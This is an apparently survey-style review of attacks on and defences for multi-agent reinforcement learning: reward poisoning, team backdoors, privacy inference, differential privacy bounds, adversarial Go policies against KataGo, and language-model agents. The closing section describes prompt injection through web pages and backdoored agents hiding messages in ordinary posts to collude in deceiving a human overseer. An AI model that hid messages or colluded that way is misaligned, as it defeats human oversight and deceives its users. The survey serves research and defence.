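In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) poisoned the rewards of StarCraft teams during training. They changed only 10% of the total reward, but the trained teams won no battles. The soldiers had learned to run away together. Both training algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO, failed this test, although MAPPO had been somewhat more robust in others.

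For comparison, Liu, Cullen and colleagues computed a guarantee for offline learning that limits the loss to half when up to 7% of the data is poisoned. The two results are compatible because the guarantee covers a single learner with a fixed dataset and a defence built into its training. The StarCraft teams had no defence and gathered their own data, so early mistakes could affect everything they learned afterwards.

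Backdoors have had less testing in teams. According to Zhu and colleagues, attacks newer than BackdooRL, such as MARNet (2022) and BLAST (2026), use interactions within a team to spread one corrupted agent's influence through its honest teammates. If so, an operator could inspect every honest agent and find nothing wrong, even though the team would fail as soon as the trigger appeared.

### Looking for a team effect

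An attack on a team might do the same damage to each agent alone, so its success does not show that teamwork made the agents vulnerable. The best evidence of a real team effect comes from the foraging tasks of Andam and colleagues, which include two versions of a game with the same grid, number of agents and attack. Only the cooperative version requires all the agents to act on a piece of food at the same moment to collect it. The table shows how much longer an episode took under attack in the ordinary and cooperative versions, for three limits on the change to each value.

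| Grid and view | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, whole grid | 6% / 11% | 76% / 189% | 193% / 227% |
| 8 × 8, two squares | 5% / 10% | 44% / 152% | 72% / 171% |
| 10 × 10, whole grid | 1% / 23% | 29% / 42% | 49% / 191% |
| 10 × 10, two squares | 12% / 34% | 21% / 69% | 52% / 79% |

The attacks did more damage in the cooperative game in every case shown here, and in 22 of the 24 cases that Andam and colleagues report. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions have different trained teams and different normal episode lengths, but it supports the hypothesis that cooperation itself makes agents more vulnerable. In the hospital, a job needing three robots at once would then be a better target than three separate deliveries.

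The choice of victims has a smaller effect. Andam and colleagues applied the same patterns either to randomly selected agents or to the agents whose observations were easiest to predict from the others'. Targeting the most predictable agents reduced the return by a further 11.5 percentage points on average in the foraging tasks and by about 6 points in the warehouse and in StarCraft. The further reduction was 58 points in one cooperative foraging task, but in a few cases this targeting made the attack slightly weaker. Their first attack remained strong as long as it reached at least half of the team.

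Attacks on one or two agents can also have little effect. In one test in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a team of eight marines won 97% of its battles when no agents were adversarially attacked, 100% when one was and 90% when two were.

Comparing an attack with a single-agent baseline shows how much an attacker gains by planning for the whole team. Zhu and colleagues compared their attack with one from single-agent research, which maximises the predicted safety cost. Their attack also plans the victims' actions jointly and allows for the other agents' attempts to compensate. It produced a higher cost in all 12 combinations of algorithm and number of victims, but only by between 4% and 54%, so the single-agent attack already did most of the damage. Results also varied so much from run to run that many of these differences are smaller than one standard deviation.

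Random noise is a less reliable baseline. For single agents, Kos and Song (2017) found in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* that carefully chosen changes were about ten times as effective as noise. In the manipulation task of Zhu and colleagues, noise on three agents caused no safety cost for one algorithm but raised the cost from 66 to 129 for another, almost matching the 130 their own attack reached. In that case, however, the noise lowered the reward, so an operator would have had a better chance of noticing it.

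The same experiments test how harm grows with the number of victims. Under the quadratic bound of Zhu and colleagues, attacking three victims could do nine times the harm of attacking one. For the version that aims directly at the safety cost, going from one victim to three multiplied the added cost by only 1.6 to 3.2. The version that tries to keep the reward high gave less regular results, and against one algorithm its added cost rose from 0.5 to 12.9.

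### Defences against unfamiliar attacks

A defence that works against the attack used in its training may fail against another. Xue and colleagues used examples labelled as honest or malicious to train a filter that identifies suspicious messages and reconstructs them. The filter brought the predator team's return almost back to normal. They then froze the filter and trained the attacker against it, and the return fell again by about 30% in one version of the game and 20% in the other.

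They responded by training a population of attackers and a population of filters against each other, so that the final defence is a mixture of filters. This raised the team's expected return in all six settings with one attacker, by up to 11% compared with a single filter, and also helped when two of four agents were malicious. The gains are modest, and an attacker outside the trained population might still find a weakness.

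Chen and colleagues attacked teams that had trained with ROMANCE, a defence that exposes agents to a varied set of attackers. Their adaptive attack was new to these teams. In the four StarCraft battles, the defence lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 percentage points when there was no attack. Under the adaptive attack, the defence raised the win rate by at most 2 points, and the two smaller teams still lost every battle.

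Preparing for a stronger kind of attacker worked better. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) compares several defences in a toy game, a foraging task and StarCraft. RMAAC, which prepares agents for false observations, resisted them but failed when the attacker changed actions instead. The paper's own method, EIR-MAPPO, prepares a team for members that may act in any way. It also resisted false observations, although it was not trained on them. This again suggests that a hostile robot is a stronger threat than false observations.

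Robust training does not always reduce normal performance. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) trains teams for the worst case within a set of possible environments, and in several cases the teams also did better in the original environment. The paper suggests that the training compensates for errors that arise because each agent sees only part of the environment. In StarCraft, where the test added random noise to the enemies' positions, the benefit grew with the size of the set and then shrank. A defence against random noise may do little against an attacker who chooses the changes.

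### Rewards, frozen victims and familiar games

Most of these studies measure damage mainly by reward or win rate, which can miss much of the harm. In Liu and colleagues' navigation task, the most effective white-box attack lowered the reward by 33% but reduced the number of landmarks covered by 65%. Andam and colleagues argue that delay deserves more attention because an attacker with limited access may be unable to stop a team but can still slow it down. In their worst case, an episode took almost four times as long as usual. In a hospital, a late delivery can matter even if the robots eventually complete every job and collect every reward.

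The victims' policies are nearly always frozen, so an attacker can practise against a team that never adapts. Liu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that operators of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then fix it. That is reasonable, but an operator who noticed a series of failures would probably retrain the robots or take them out of service. Of the attacks described here, only those of Xue and colleagues were tested against a defender that adapted to them.

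The range of games is also narrow. Lin et al., Liu et al., Guo et al., Xue et al., Chen et al. and Andam et al. all used StarCraft battles, where losing one soldier early can decide the outcome. Results from these battles may exaggerate the effect of an attack on robots whose jobs are mostly independent.

A simulator also pauses while the attacker calculates. Zhu and colleagues' attack needed about 0.6 seconds per step, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than eight metres. The attacker would need a faster method, or would have to prepare the false readings in advance and lose the ability to react.

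## Privacy: what can be inferred and what can be guaranteed

Somebody could work out the layout of a locked pharmacy from how the hospital team's robots move, and the operator might not notice. Sometimes an attacker can obtain private information without inferring it. Lei and colleagues point out that treatment systems based on reinforcement learning transmit health data in plaintext. Encryption solves that problem, but it does not hide what a trained agent's actions reveal.

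### The map, the training data and the policy

In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) noticed that an agent trained to cross a grid kept to its old route after they removed all the obstacles. The agent had memorised its training map, so its behaviour contained information about the map.

They then tried to recover 20 random floor plans of 7 × 7 cells from agents trained on them. The attacker had only black-box access to the agent's policy, but knew the reward function and some rules that every plan obeyed, such as walls one cell thick. The attack is a genetic algorithm:

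1. Generate random floor plans that obey the rules.
2. Find the best policy for each plan and count the situations in which it acts as the victim does.
3. Keep the plans with the highest scores, combine pairs of good plans, change a few cells at random, and repeat from step 2.

The attack recovered 95.8% of the cells when the victim revealed the probability of each action, and 89.6% when it revealed only the action it chose. On a plan of 49 cells, that means about two wrong cells in the first case and five in the second. Each attack took a little over an hour. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's contribution, because generating random plans and keeping the best one already recovered 69% and 61% of the cells, respectively.

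In a second experiment, the attacker had to pick the right training environment from a list of candidates. The attacker trained several policies in each environment, ran all of them in every environment, and trained a classifier to recognise the pattern of rewards.

| Task | Possible environments | Correct by chance | Correct with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 6 | 17% | 81.3% |
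| Running robot | 6 | 17% | 82.3% |
| Walking robot | 9 | 11% | 88.9% |
| Racing car | 5 | 20% | 94.3% |

The racing environments differed in how slippery the surfaces were, which might reveal the weather or the road material.

Membership inference means working out whether given data was in the training set. Pan and colleagues thought it did not apply to reinforcement learning, because an agent collects its data while it learns. Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by attacking an offline learner and testing whole runs instead of single steps. Their attacker trains copies of the learner on runs whose membership is known, then pairs training runs with runs produced by the trained copies. It trains a classifier to tell, from the actions alone, whether the copy that produced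 one run was trained on the other, and then applies the classifier to the victim.

In three simulated locomotion tasks, the attack was more than 84% accurate for single runs and more than 97% accurate for groups of runs. Much of the information came from the order of the steps. When Gomrokchi and colleagues shuffled the steps in the classifier's training data, its accuracy fell significantly. The victim's training also shuffles steps, but evidently this does not remove the pattern from the finished policy.

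An attack with 84% accuracy can still produce many false positives. Suppose one candidate run in a hundred was in the training set, and the attack is right 84% of the time for members and non-members alike. Then only about 5% of the runs it labels as members really are members.

Longer runs leaked more. Gomrokchi and colleagues' explanation is that longer runs produced better policies, whose behaviour was more closely related to the training data. Pan and colleagues expect a policy that works in many environments to leak less. Both may be right. If so, a robot trained to perform very well in one building would leak the most, and training it in several buildings might help.

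The third target is the policy itself. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, copied policies by imitation learning, which trains a new agent to act like an observed one. They then used the copies to prepare attacks on the originals. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) explains formally why this works. Stealing a policy is an imitation problem if the thief and an ordinary imitator search the same class of policies. The thief collects states and the victim's actions in them, trains an imitator, and repeats until the copy is good enough. Advances in imitation learning made for legitimate uses therefore also help people steal policies.

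### From one agent to a team

All of these experiments attacked single agents. There seems to be no reliable count of inference attacks on multi-agent learning, and the surveys disagree even about the single-agent ones. Researchers designing privacy defences for several agents argue largely by analogy. For example, *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gohari, Hale and Topcu, 2023) cites the floor-plan attack of Pan and colleagues, while Qiao and Wang cite evidence that learning algorithms memorise individual training examples.

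The analogy is reasonable. If all the robots run the same policy, for example, copying one robot's policy copies the whole team's. But it leaves out what the robots can learn about one another, which may matter if they belong to different owners. Even without sending messages, the hospital robots can learn about one another from their shared reward. If robot 1 receives a reward while it is waiting, and it can see robot 2 in the corridor, it can infer that robot 3 has just delivered a parcel.

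### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy, which Liu, Cullen and colleagues used against poisoning, relies on random noise to ensure that one record has little effect on what an algorithm outputs. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *More Than Privacy*, give the standard definition. For any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $\Omega$ of outputs, a randomised algorithm $M$ must satisfy

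$$\Pr[M(D) \in \Omega] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in \Omega] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ allows for a small probability that the first term alone does not hold.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Any attack amounts to a rule that looks at the output and answers "member" or "not a member". Let $\Omega$ be the set of outputs for which it answers "member", let $D$ contain the record in question, and let $D'$ contain another one instead. Then

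$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, an attack that wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 1.6% of members. This bound holds whatever the attacker knows or computes. It also holds when $M$ trains a whole team, provided the definition covers everything the attacker sees.

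The limit also determines how much privacy would rule out the attacks of Gomrokchi and colleagues. If half of the candidates are members and $\delta = 0$, no attack can be right more than $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ of the time. Keeping accuracy below 84% therefore requires $\varepsilon$ below 1.66 for each run. Keeping it below 97% for groups of 50 runs requires $\varepsilon$ below 3.48 for the group, or about 0.07 per run.

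Differential privacy does not protect the other two targets in the same way. The hospital's floor plan influences every record, so hiding any one record does not hide the plan. A robot that has learned to navigate the building will reveal something about its layout, however private its training was. Differential privacy also does not stop a thief from copying the policy, although the copy reveals no more about the training records than the original does.

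*Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Pike-Burke and colleagues, 2020) uses Pan and colleagues' floor-plan attack as motivation, but its guarantee protects an individual user's states and rewards. Its algorithm deliberately estimates the rules of the environment that all users share, which is the kind of information the attack extracted.

### One person, many records

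The definition protects one record, but the hospital wants to protect a person. Protecting a record also protects the person when a dataset has only one photograph of each person. But a nurse who works near the robots may appear at hundreds of consecutive steps, on many days, and in the records of all three robots. Removing one of those steps hides almost nothing, because the steps before and after it show the same nurse in nearly the same place.

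If a person's data fills $k$ records, the guarantee for that person has $k\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$. The table shows the effect when each record has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0:

| Records about one person | Total $\varepsilon$ | Factor $e^\varepsilon$ | Most members found at 1% false positives | Highest accuracy if half are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 62% |
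| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5% | 82% |
| 10 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

With ten records, the guarantee almost disappears. A nonzero $\delta$ also grows, by a factor of about 227.

Dividing the data among the robots improves privacy only if each person's records stay with one robot. Zhu, Ye and colleagues give two rules for combining private computations: the total $\varepsilon$ is the largest single value if the computations use separate parts of the data, and the sum of the values if they use the same data. Suppose each of three robots trains privately with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A patient visited only by robot 1 has a total of 0.5, while a nurse who appears once in each robot's records has a total of 1.5. If the nurse appears ten times in each robot's records, the total is 15, and the factor $e^{15}$ exceeds three million.

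An operator can protect a larger unit, such as everything recorded about one person, by adding enough noise to hide all of it. This requires knowing which records concern the same person, and the extra noise makes learning harder.

### The cost of privacy for one learner

Theorists usually treat each episode as one user's record, so the guarantee covers all the correlated steps in that episode. Suppose each episode in the hospital is a delivery to one patient. The learner receives the patient's needs as part of the state and sends the robot a series of actions.

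Standard differential privacy does not work here because it requires the robot's actions to depend very little on the patient's record, so the robot cannot go to different wards for different patients. Garcelon and colleagues cite a proof that, under this requirement, regret on some problems must grow in proportion to time, so the learner never approaches the best policy.

Joint differential privacy avoids this by leaving a user's own actions out of the protected output. Someone who sees the actions sent to all the other users should still learn little about that user. Chowdhury and Zhou (2021) note in *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* that this protects a user even if all the others collude, as long as the user does not make their own actions public. This condition is reasonable for a website's recommendations but harder to meet with a hospital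 robot, because anyone in the corridor can see which ward it enters.

Under joint privacy the learner still receives the true data, so users must trust it. Local differential privacy removes that need by adding noise before the data leaves the user. The learner sends out a policy, the user follows it using the true state, and only a noisy summary comes back. Garcelon and colleagues explain that adding noise to each step separately could create transitions that the environment would never produce. In their method, users instead send noisy totals of rewards and of visits to each state and action.

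The regret bounds for one learner show how much these two guarantees cost. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ steps in all, Chowdhury and Zhou prove upper bounds of

$$\text{joint:}\quad \sqrt{SAH^3T} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{local:}\quad \sqrt{SAH^3T} + \frac{S^2A\sqrt{H^5T}}{\varepsilon}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The second term in each is the cost of privacy. Under joint privacy it hardly grows with $T$, so the cost per episode shrinks to about a quarter when the number of episodes quadruples. Under local privacy it shrinks only to a half.

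The difference arises because a trusted learner can add noise to running totals, whereas under local privacy every user adds separate noise and all of it accumulates. Garcelon and colleagues prove that some increase in regret is unavoidable under local privacy. For the hardest problems, the lower bound on regret is multiplied by $1/\min(e^\varepsilon - 1, 1)$, which is 1.5 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 9.5 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

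### Two players and one pair of users

Qiao and Wang extended both definitions to two-player zero-sum Markov games by putting a pair of users in place of a single user.

Regret also needs a new definition, because neither player has a best policy independent of the other. For episode $k$, with policies $\mu^k$ and $\nu^k$, it is

$$V^{\dagger,\nu^k} - V^{\mu^k,\dagger}$$

The first term is the return the first player could get with a best response to $\nu^k$. The second is the return the first player gets if the opponent plays a best response to $\mu^k$. The difference is 0 when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

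Their algorithm counts how often each state and pair of actions occurs, adds noise to the counts, and estimates the rules of the game from the result. It then computes optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the return, with a wider gap to allow for the noise. With $A$ and $B$ actions for the two players, the bounds are as follows, again ignoring constants and logarithms:

| | Without privacy | Added by joint privacy | Added by local privacy |
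|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | $\sqrt{H^2SABT}$ | $H^3S^2AB/\varepsilon$ | $S^2AB\sqrt{H^5T}/\varepsilon$ |
| Lower bound | $\sqrt{H^2S(A+B)T}$ | $HS(A+B)/\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{HS(A+B)T}/\varepsilon$ |

When $B = 1$, the game has one real player and the upper bounds match the best known for a single learner. In this respect, the privacy guarantee carries over from one agent to two. The bounds' dependence on $\varepsilon$ is also optimal, but their dependence on the size of the game may be far from optimal.

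Suppose two courier robots compete in a building with 1,000 states, each with six actions, in episodes of 200 steps and with $\varepsilon = 1$. Regret can never exceed 200 per episode, since the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. In the upper bound, the regret added by joint privacy averages more than 200 per episode for the first 1.4 trillion episodes, while in the lower bound it falls below 200 after 12,000. The true amount lies between these bounds, so the robots' operator can learn very little from the theorem. Qiao and Wang suggest that algorithms that do not estimate the rules of the game might do better.

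Local privacy adds a lot of noise, even in absolute terms. In one episode, the true count for a given state and pair of actions at step $h$ is 0 or 1, but the algorithm adds noise with a typical size of about 566 when $H = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. Summed over many episodes, the noise partly cancels out, but its typical size exceeds even the largest possible count until 320,000 episodes.

The definition also leaves out a good deal:

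- It covers two players with opposed interests, whereas a hospital team has several members and a shared reward.
- It offers no protection within a pair, because each player observes the state and the other's actions.
- It assumes that every pair is new. Qiao and Wang suggest grouping a returning pair's episodes together, as Chowdhury and Zhou do for single users, but the algorithm adds only enough noise to hide one episode. Somebody who plays one episode with each of ten partners also appears in ten records, and grouping by pair does not link them.

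### Training a team without pooling its data

The method of Gohari and colleagues, called PE-VDN, addresses privacy within a cooperative team. The ordinary VDN algorithm collects every robot's records in one place and estimates the team's return as a sum of one estimate $Q_i$ per robot. Gohari and colleagues observed that robot $i$ can train its own part of the network if it knows a single number about the rest of the team, the total error

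$$r + \sum_i m_i, \qquad m_i = \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(\tau_i', a') - Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$$

Here $\tau_i$ and $\tau_i'$ are what robot $i$ has observed before and after its action $a_i$. The observations themselves never leave the robot.

Each $m_i$ still reveals something about them, so the robots compute the sum by secret sharing. Every robot splits its number into random parts that add up to the number, and gives one part to each robot. In this example the arithmetic wraps round at 100:

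| | Secret number | Part for robot 1 | Part for robot 2 | Part for robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 12 | 47 | 88 | 77 |
| Robot 2 | 30 | 61 | 9 | 60 |
| Robot 3 | 5 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Sum | 47 | 28 | 32 | 87 |

The robots announce 28, 32 and 87, which add up to 147, or 47 after wrapping round at 100. No robot has seen another robot's secret number. The method assumes that no eavesdropper intercepts all the parts that one robot sends.

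Secret sharing hides the individual numbers but not their sum. Robot 3 can subtract its own 5 and learn that the other two numbers add up to 42. If robots 2 and 3 cooperate, they can work out robot 1's number exactly. The noise for differential privacy does not prevent this, because each robot adds it later, when it updates its network.

That noise protects the training records from outsiders who observe the trained robots. Standard proofs for this kind of training assume a fixed data set, whereas a robot's records keep changing. Gohari and colleagues rely on the robot discarding old runs, which limits how many updates each run directly influences. If each run starts afresh, later runs depend on earlier ones only through networks that already contain noise. Under differential privacy, further use of a private output does not weaken the guarantee. A changed record is therefore easier to deal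 with here than in the proof of Levine and Feizi, where it could spoil all the later data.

In StarCraft battles between two teams of three, PE-VDN reached 80% of the ordinary win rate with $\varepsilon = 2.90$ and $\delta = 0.00049$. Secret sharing had no noticeable effect on the win rate, so the noise caused the drop. At a false positive rate of 1%, these values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limit an attacker to identifying at most 18% of members. But they allow an accuracy of up to about 95% when half of the candidates are members, so they would not rule out an attack as accurate as the one by Gomrokchi and colleagues.

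Both versions of the paper report $\varepsilon$ as 2.90, even though they compute it with different formulas. The preprint divides it by a quantity called the buffer throughput, while the published version by Gohari and colleagues does not, so the formulas agree only when the throughput is 1.

The proof also tracks the records of one agent. Through the shared sum, robot 1's record influences the networks of all three robots, and an observer can watch all three. Adding the three $\varepsilon$ values gives 8.7, or a factor of about 6,000. A more careful calculation would probably give a smaller $\varepsilon$, but an operator should ask for a value that covers the whole team.

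The method also assumes that the team's return is a sum of individual parts. This may fail when three robots must lift a bed together, and Gohari and colleagues leave less restrictive algorithms to future work. They tested PE-VDN on one small map, so we don't know how much more performance is lost to privacy as the team grows.

Robots that exchange messages while working need separate protection. In *DPMAC*, Zhao, Ze and colleagues (2023) give each agent a message sender with its own differential privacy guarantee. The sender learns to adjust its messages to the noise added for privacy, which makes training more stable than adding fixed noise to finished messages. They also prove that a Nash equilibrium exists in cooperative learning with such messages. Qiao and Wang point out that neither DPMAC nor PE-VDN has a regret bound.

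### Noise against a bad adviser, and noise as cover

Differential privacy can also limit the influence of a hostile agent. Zhu, Ye and colleagues describe a method by Ye and others for robots that ask their neighbours for advice. The robot picks an adviser at random, with probabilities that depend on the neighbours' past rewards:

$$\Pr(\text{adviser } j) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\, q_j}{2\Delta}\right)$$

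Here $q_j$ is adviser $j$'s score and $\Delta$ is the most that one record can change a score. Suppose a good adviser has a score of 1, a malicious one deserves 0, and $\Delta$ is 1. The table shows how often the robot picks the malicious adviser:

| Score of the malicious adviser | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as it deserves | 27% | 44% |
| 1, after lying about its record | 50% | 50% |

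A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces what the attacker gains by lying, but only because the robot already chooses almost at random. The method therefore suits a team in which most advisers are honest and bad advice does limited harm. Zhu, Ye and colleagues report that, when malicious agents were present, it performed better than broadcasting requests to all neighbours and used less communication. However, the robots cannot identify the malicious agent, so it stays in the team.

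Privacy noise can also help an attacker hide. Qiao and Wang cite *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hossain and Lee, 2023), a paper on poisoning attacks in multi-agent learning that use this noise to evade detection. This is possible because of how differential privacy is defined. Suppose an attacker replaces the true value in a robot's message with a false one before the robot adds its noise. An inspector who sees only noisy messages has to tell one input from another, as in membership inference, so the same limit applies. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 per message, an inspector who raises a false alarm for 1% of honest messages can catch at most 1.6% of false ones.

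Repeated messages make it easier for the inspector to detect the attacker, just as they make it easier to identify a nurse. Over ten false messages, the total $\varepsilon$ is 5, and the limit is too weak to protect the attacker. An inspector who can check messages against other evidence, such as a fixed camera in the corridor, may need fewer messages.

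## Evidence from systems in use and from language-model agents

Nearly all the attacks described so far took place in simulators or games, against agents that the researchers controlled. Companies already run self-driving cars on public roads, but Demontis and colleagues found that studies of attacks on driving agents also rely largely on simulators, and called the effect on real vehicles uncertain. The researchers probably used simulators because real cars are expensive. The studies also tend to ignore sensor noise, calibration errors, delays and the weather, any of which could make an attack fail.

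Only a few of the attacks would be feasible on a street. Demontis and colleagues cite two, and in both the attacker paints a pattern on the road. A car's surroundings change faster than an attacker can compute new false images, so some researchers look for a universal perturbation, a single pattern prepared in advance that misleads the agent in many situations. Attacks in the field may also be hard to recognise. For example, a rival courier's robot could learn to stall a hospital robot by standing in doorways, which would leave no forged data in the hospital's logs.

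The minority-influence attack on a robot swarm used real machines, but only in an experiment. The closest case to an attack on a system in public use comes from the board game Go.

### A superhuman program that loses to a weak opponent

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by self-play, with copies of the same network playing both sides. It chooses moves with a tree search that uses the network to judge possible continuations. Its developers measure the amount of search in visits per move.

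Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, combined tree search with the trained-opponent method of Gleave et al. Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During search, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, without access to the network's parameters.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo against premature passing, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

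They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a different weakness. The new attacker, which took 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also works without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
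|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search clearly helps KataGo, but the attack's win rate at ten million visits was measured over only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

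The attacker plays badly and loses to human amateurs, but its win rate against KataGo puts an upper bound on KataGo's worst-case score. A perfect player that takes black and white equally often scores at least 50% against any opponent. If the test games divided the colours evenly, KataGo's worst-case score at 4,096 visits is below 3%. In theory, idealised self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently stopped far short of one.

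One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help on KGS, a public Go server. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run, and also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. Other people have since used the strategy against four more Go programs. The trained attacker itself was much less successful against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against another. Keeping a deployed policy secret therefore gives little protection if an attacker can practise on a similar public one and understand why the attack works.

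### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions typical of the ring attack. The original attacker soon won none of 50 games against a newer network with only 32 visits. After further training against defended networks, however, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

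| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring, by an attacker from outside the nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
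| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The outside attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits. In the nine-round experiment, each defended network quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games. Each network then lost to slightly different rings, which a human player would find about as easy to handle. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest generating varied attacks with less computation, or using training methods that maintain a population of strategies.

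They also propose measuring robustness by how much computation an attacker needs. This measure resembles the budget in a risk bound, but an experiment can only give an upper limit on it. The outside attacker succeeded with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, and another attack might need even less.

Top players have continued to beat Go programs, though not always by exploiting a blind spot. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. The match is evidence about ordinary playing strength. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and won the second game by protecting that lead. KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

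A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie described something closer to the ring attack. In 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he says that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to play senselessly, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Ke gave no new win rates, but his remark suggests that strong players still think they can exploit the weakness.

### From two players to a team

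KataGo is good evidence that a program can perform excellently on average and still do badly in the worst case, even when it trains entirely by competing. The attack required only legal moves and a victim with a fixed policy, and a rival of the hospital team could attack under the same conditions. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore unusual positions. A team whose robots all run one policy and train only with one another might develop similar blind spots, but experiments on Go cannot confirm this.

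Go also allows an unusually strong guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium policy is sure of a minimum expected result against every opponent. An equilibrium among three robots guarantees only that no robot can raise its own return by changing its policy alone. If all of them keep left and robot 2 switches to the right, robot 2 loses reward in the resulting collisions, but so does robot 1. Robot 2's loss will not deter an attacker who wants collisions. Even perfect learning would therefore protect the hospital team less than it would protect a Go program.

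Go has no teammates, private observations or messages either. Only one player loses, so the experiments don't show how damage spreads through a team or whether other members can compensate.

### Agents that exchange text

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as searching the web, running code or writing to another agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes groups of such agents that negotiate purchases or arrange appointments for different people. The agents often communicate in free text instead of a fixed format, and their goals may conflict.

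All five attack vectors from the survey by Standen and colleagues have counterparts here:

| Vector | Example with language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Observation perturbation | Someone hides an instruction in a web page that the agent reads |
| Action perturbation | Someone changes the account number after the agent orders a payment |
| Communication perturbation | Someone rewrites one agent's message on its way to another |
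| Malicious communications | An outside agent sends a false request |
| Natural adversarial examples | A rival trading agent places permitted orders that draw another into bad deals |

The attack vectors carry over to language-model agents more easily than the bounds do. Changing "before" to "after" in a payment instruction alters only one word but may reverse the instruction's meaning, so limiting an attacker to small changes offers little protection. The range of possible harm is also wider. A false message can make a hospital robot choose the wrong one of six actions, but it might make a language-model agent write and run a new program.

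An operator can certify the hospital team by running the same three robots thousands of times. But language-model agents trained separately by different companies may meet for the first time while doing a real job, and a certificate for one group may not hold after a member is replaced or updated. Schroeder de Witt writes that research on multi-agent learning shows only part of how agents trained in advance respond to one another.

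Secret collusion does not fit well into any of the five vectors. In one of Schroeder de Witt's examples, two agents with backdoors hide messages to each other in ordinary posts on a shared board and use them to coordinate in deceiving a human user. Nobody alters the posts in transit, and each one looks harmless to the person overseeing the board. A Markov game could represent the two agents as players with a common reward, but a taxonomy that classifies attacks by which input the attacker changed would not capture the agreement between them.

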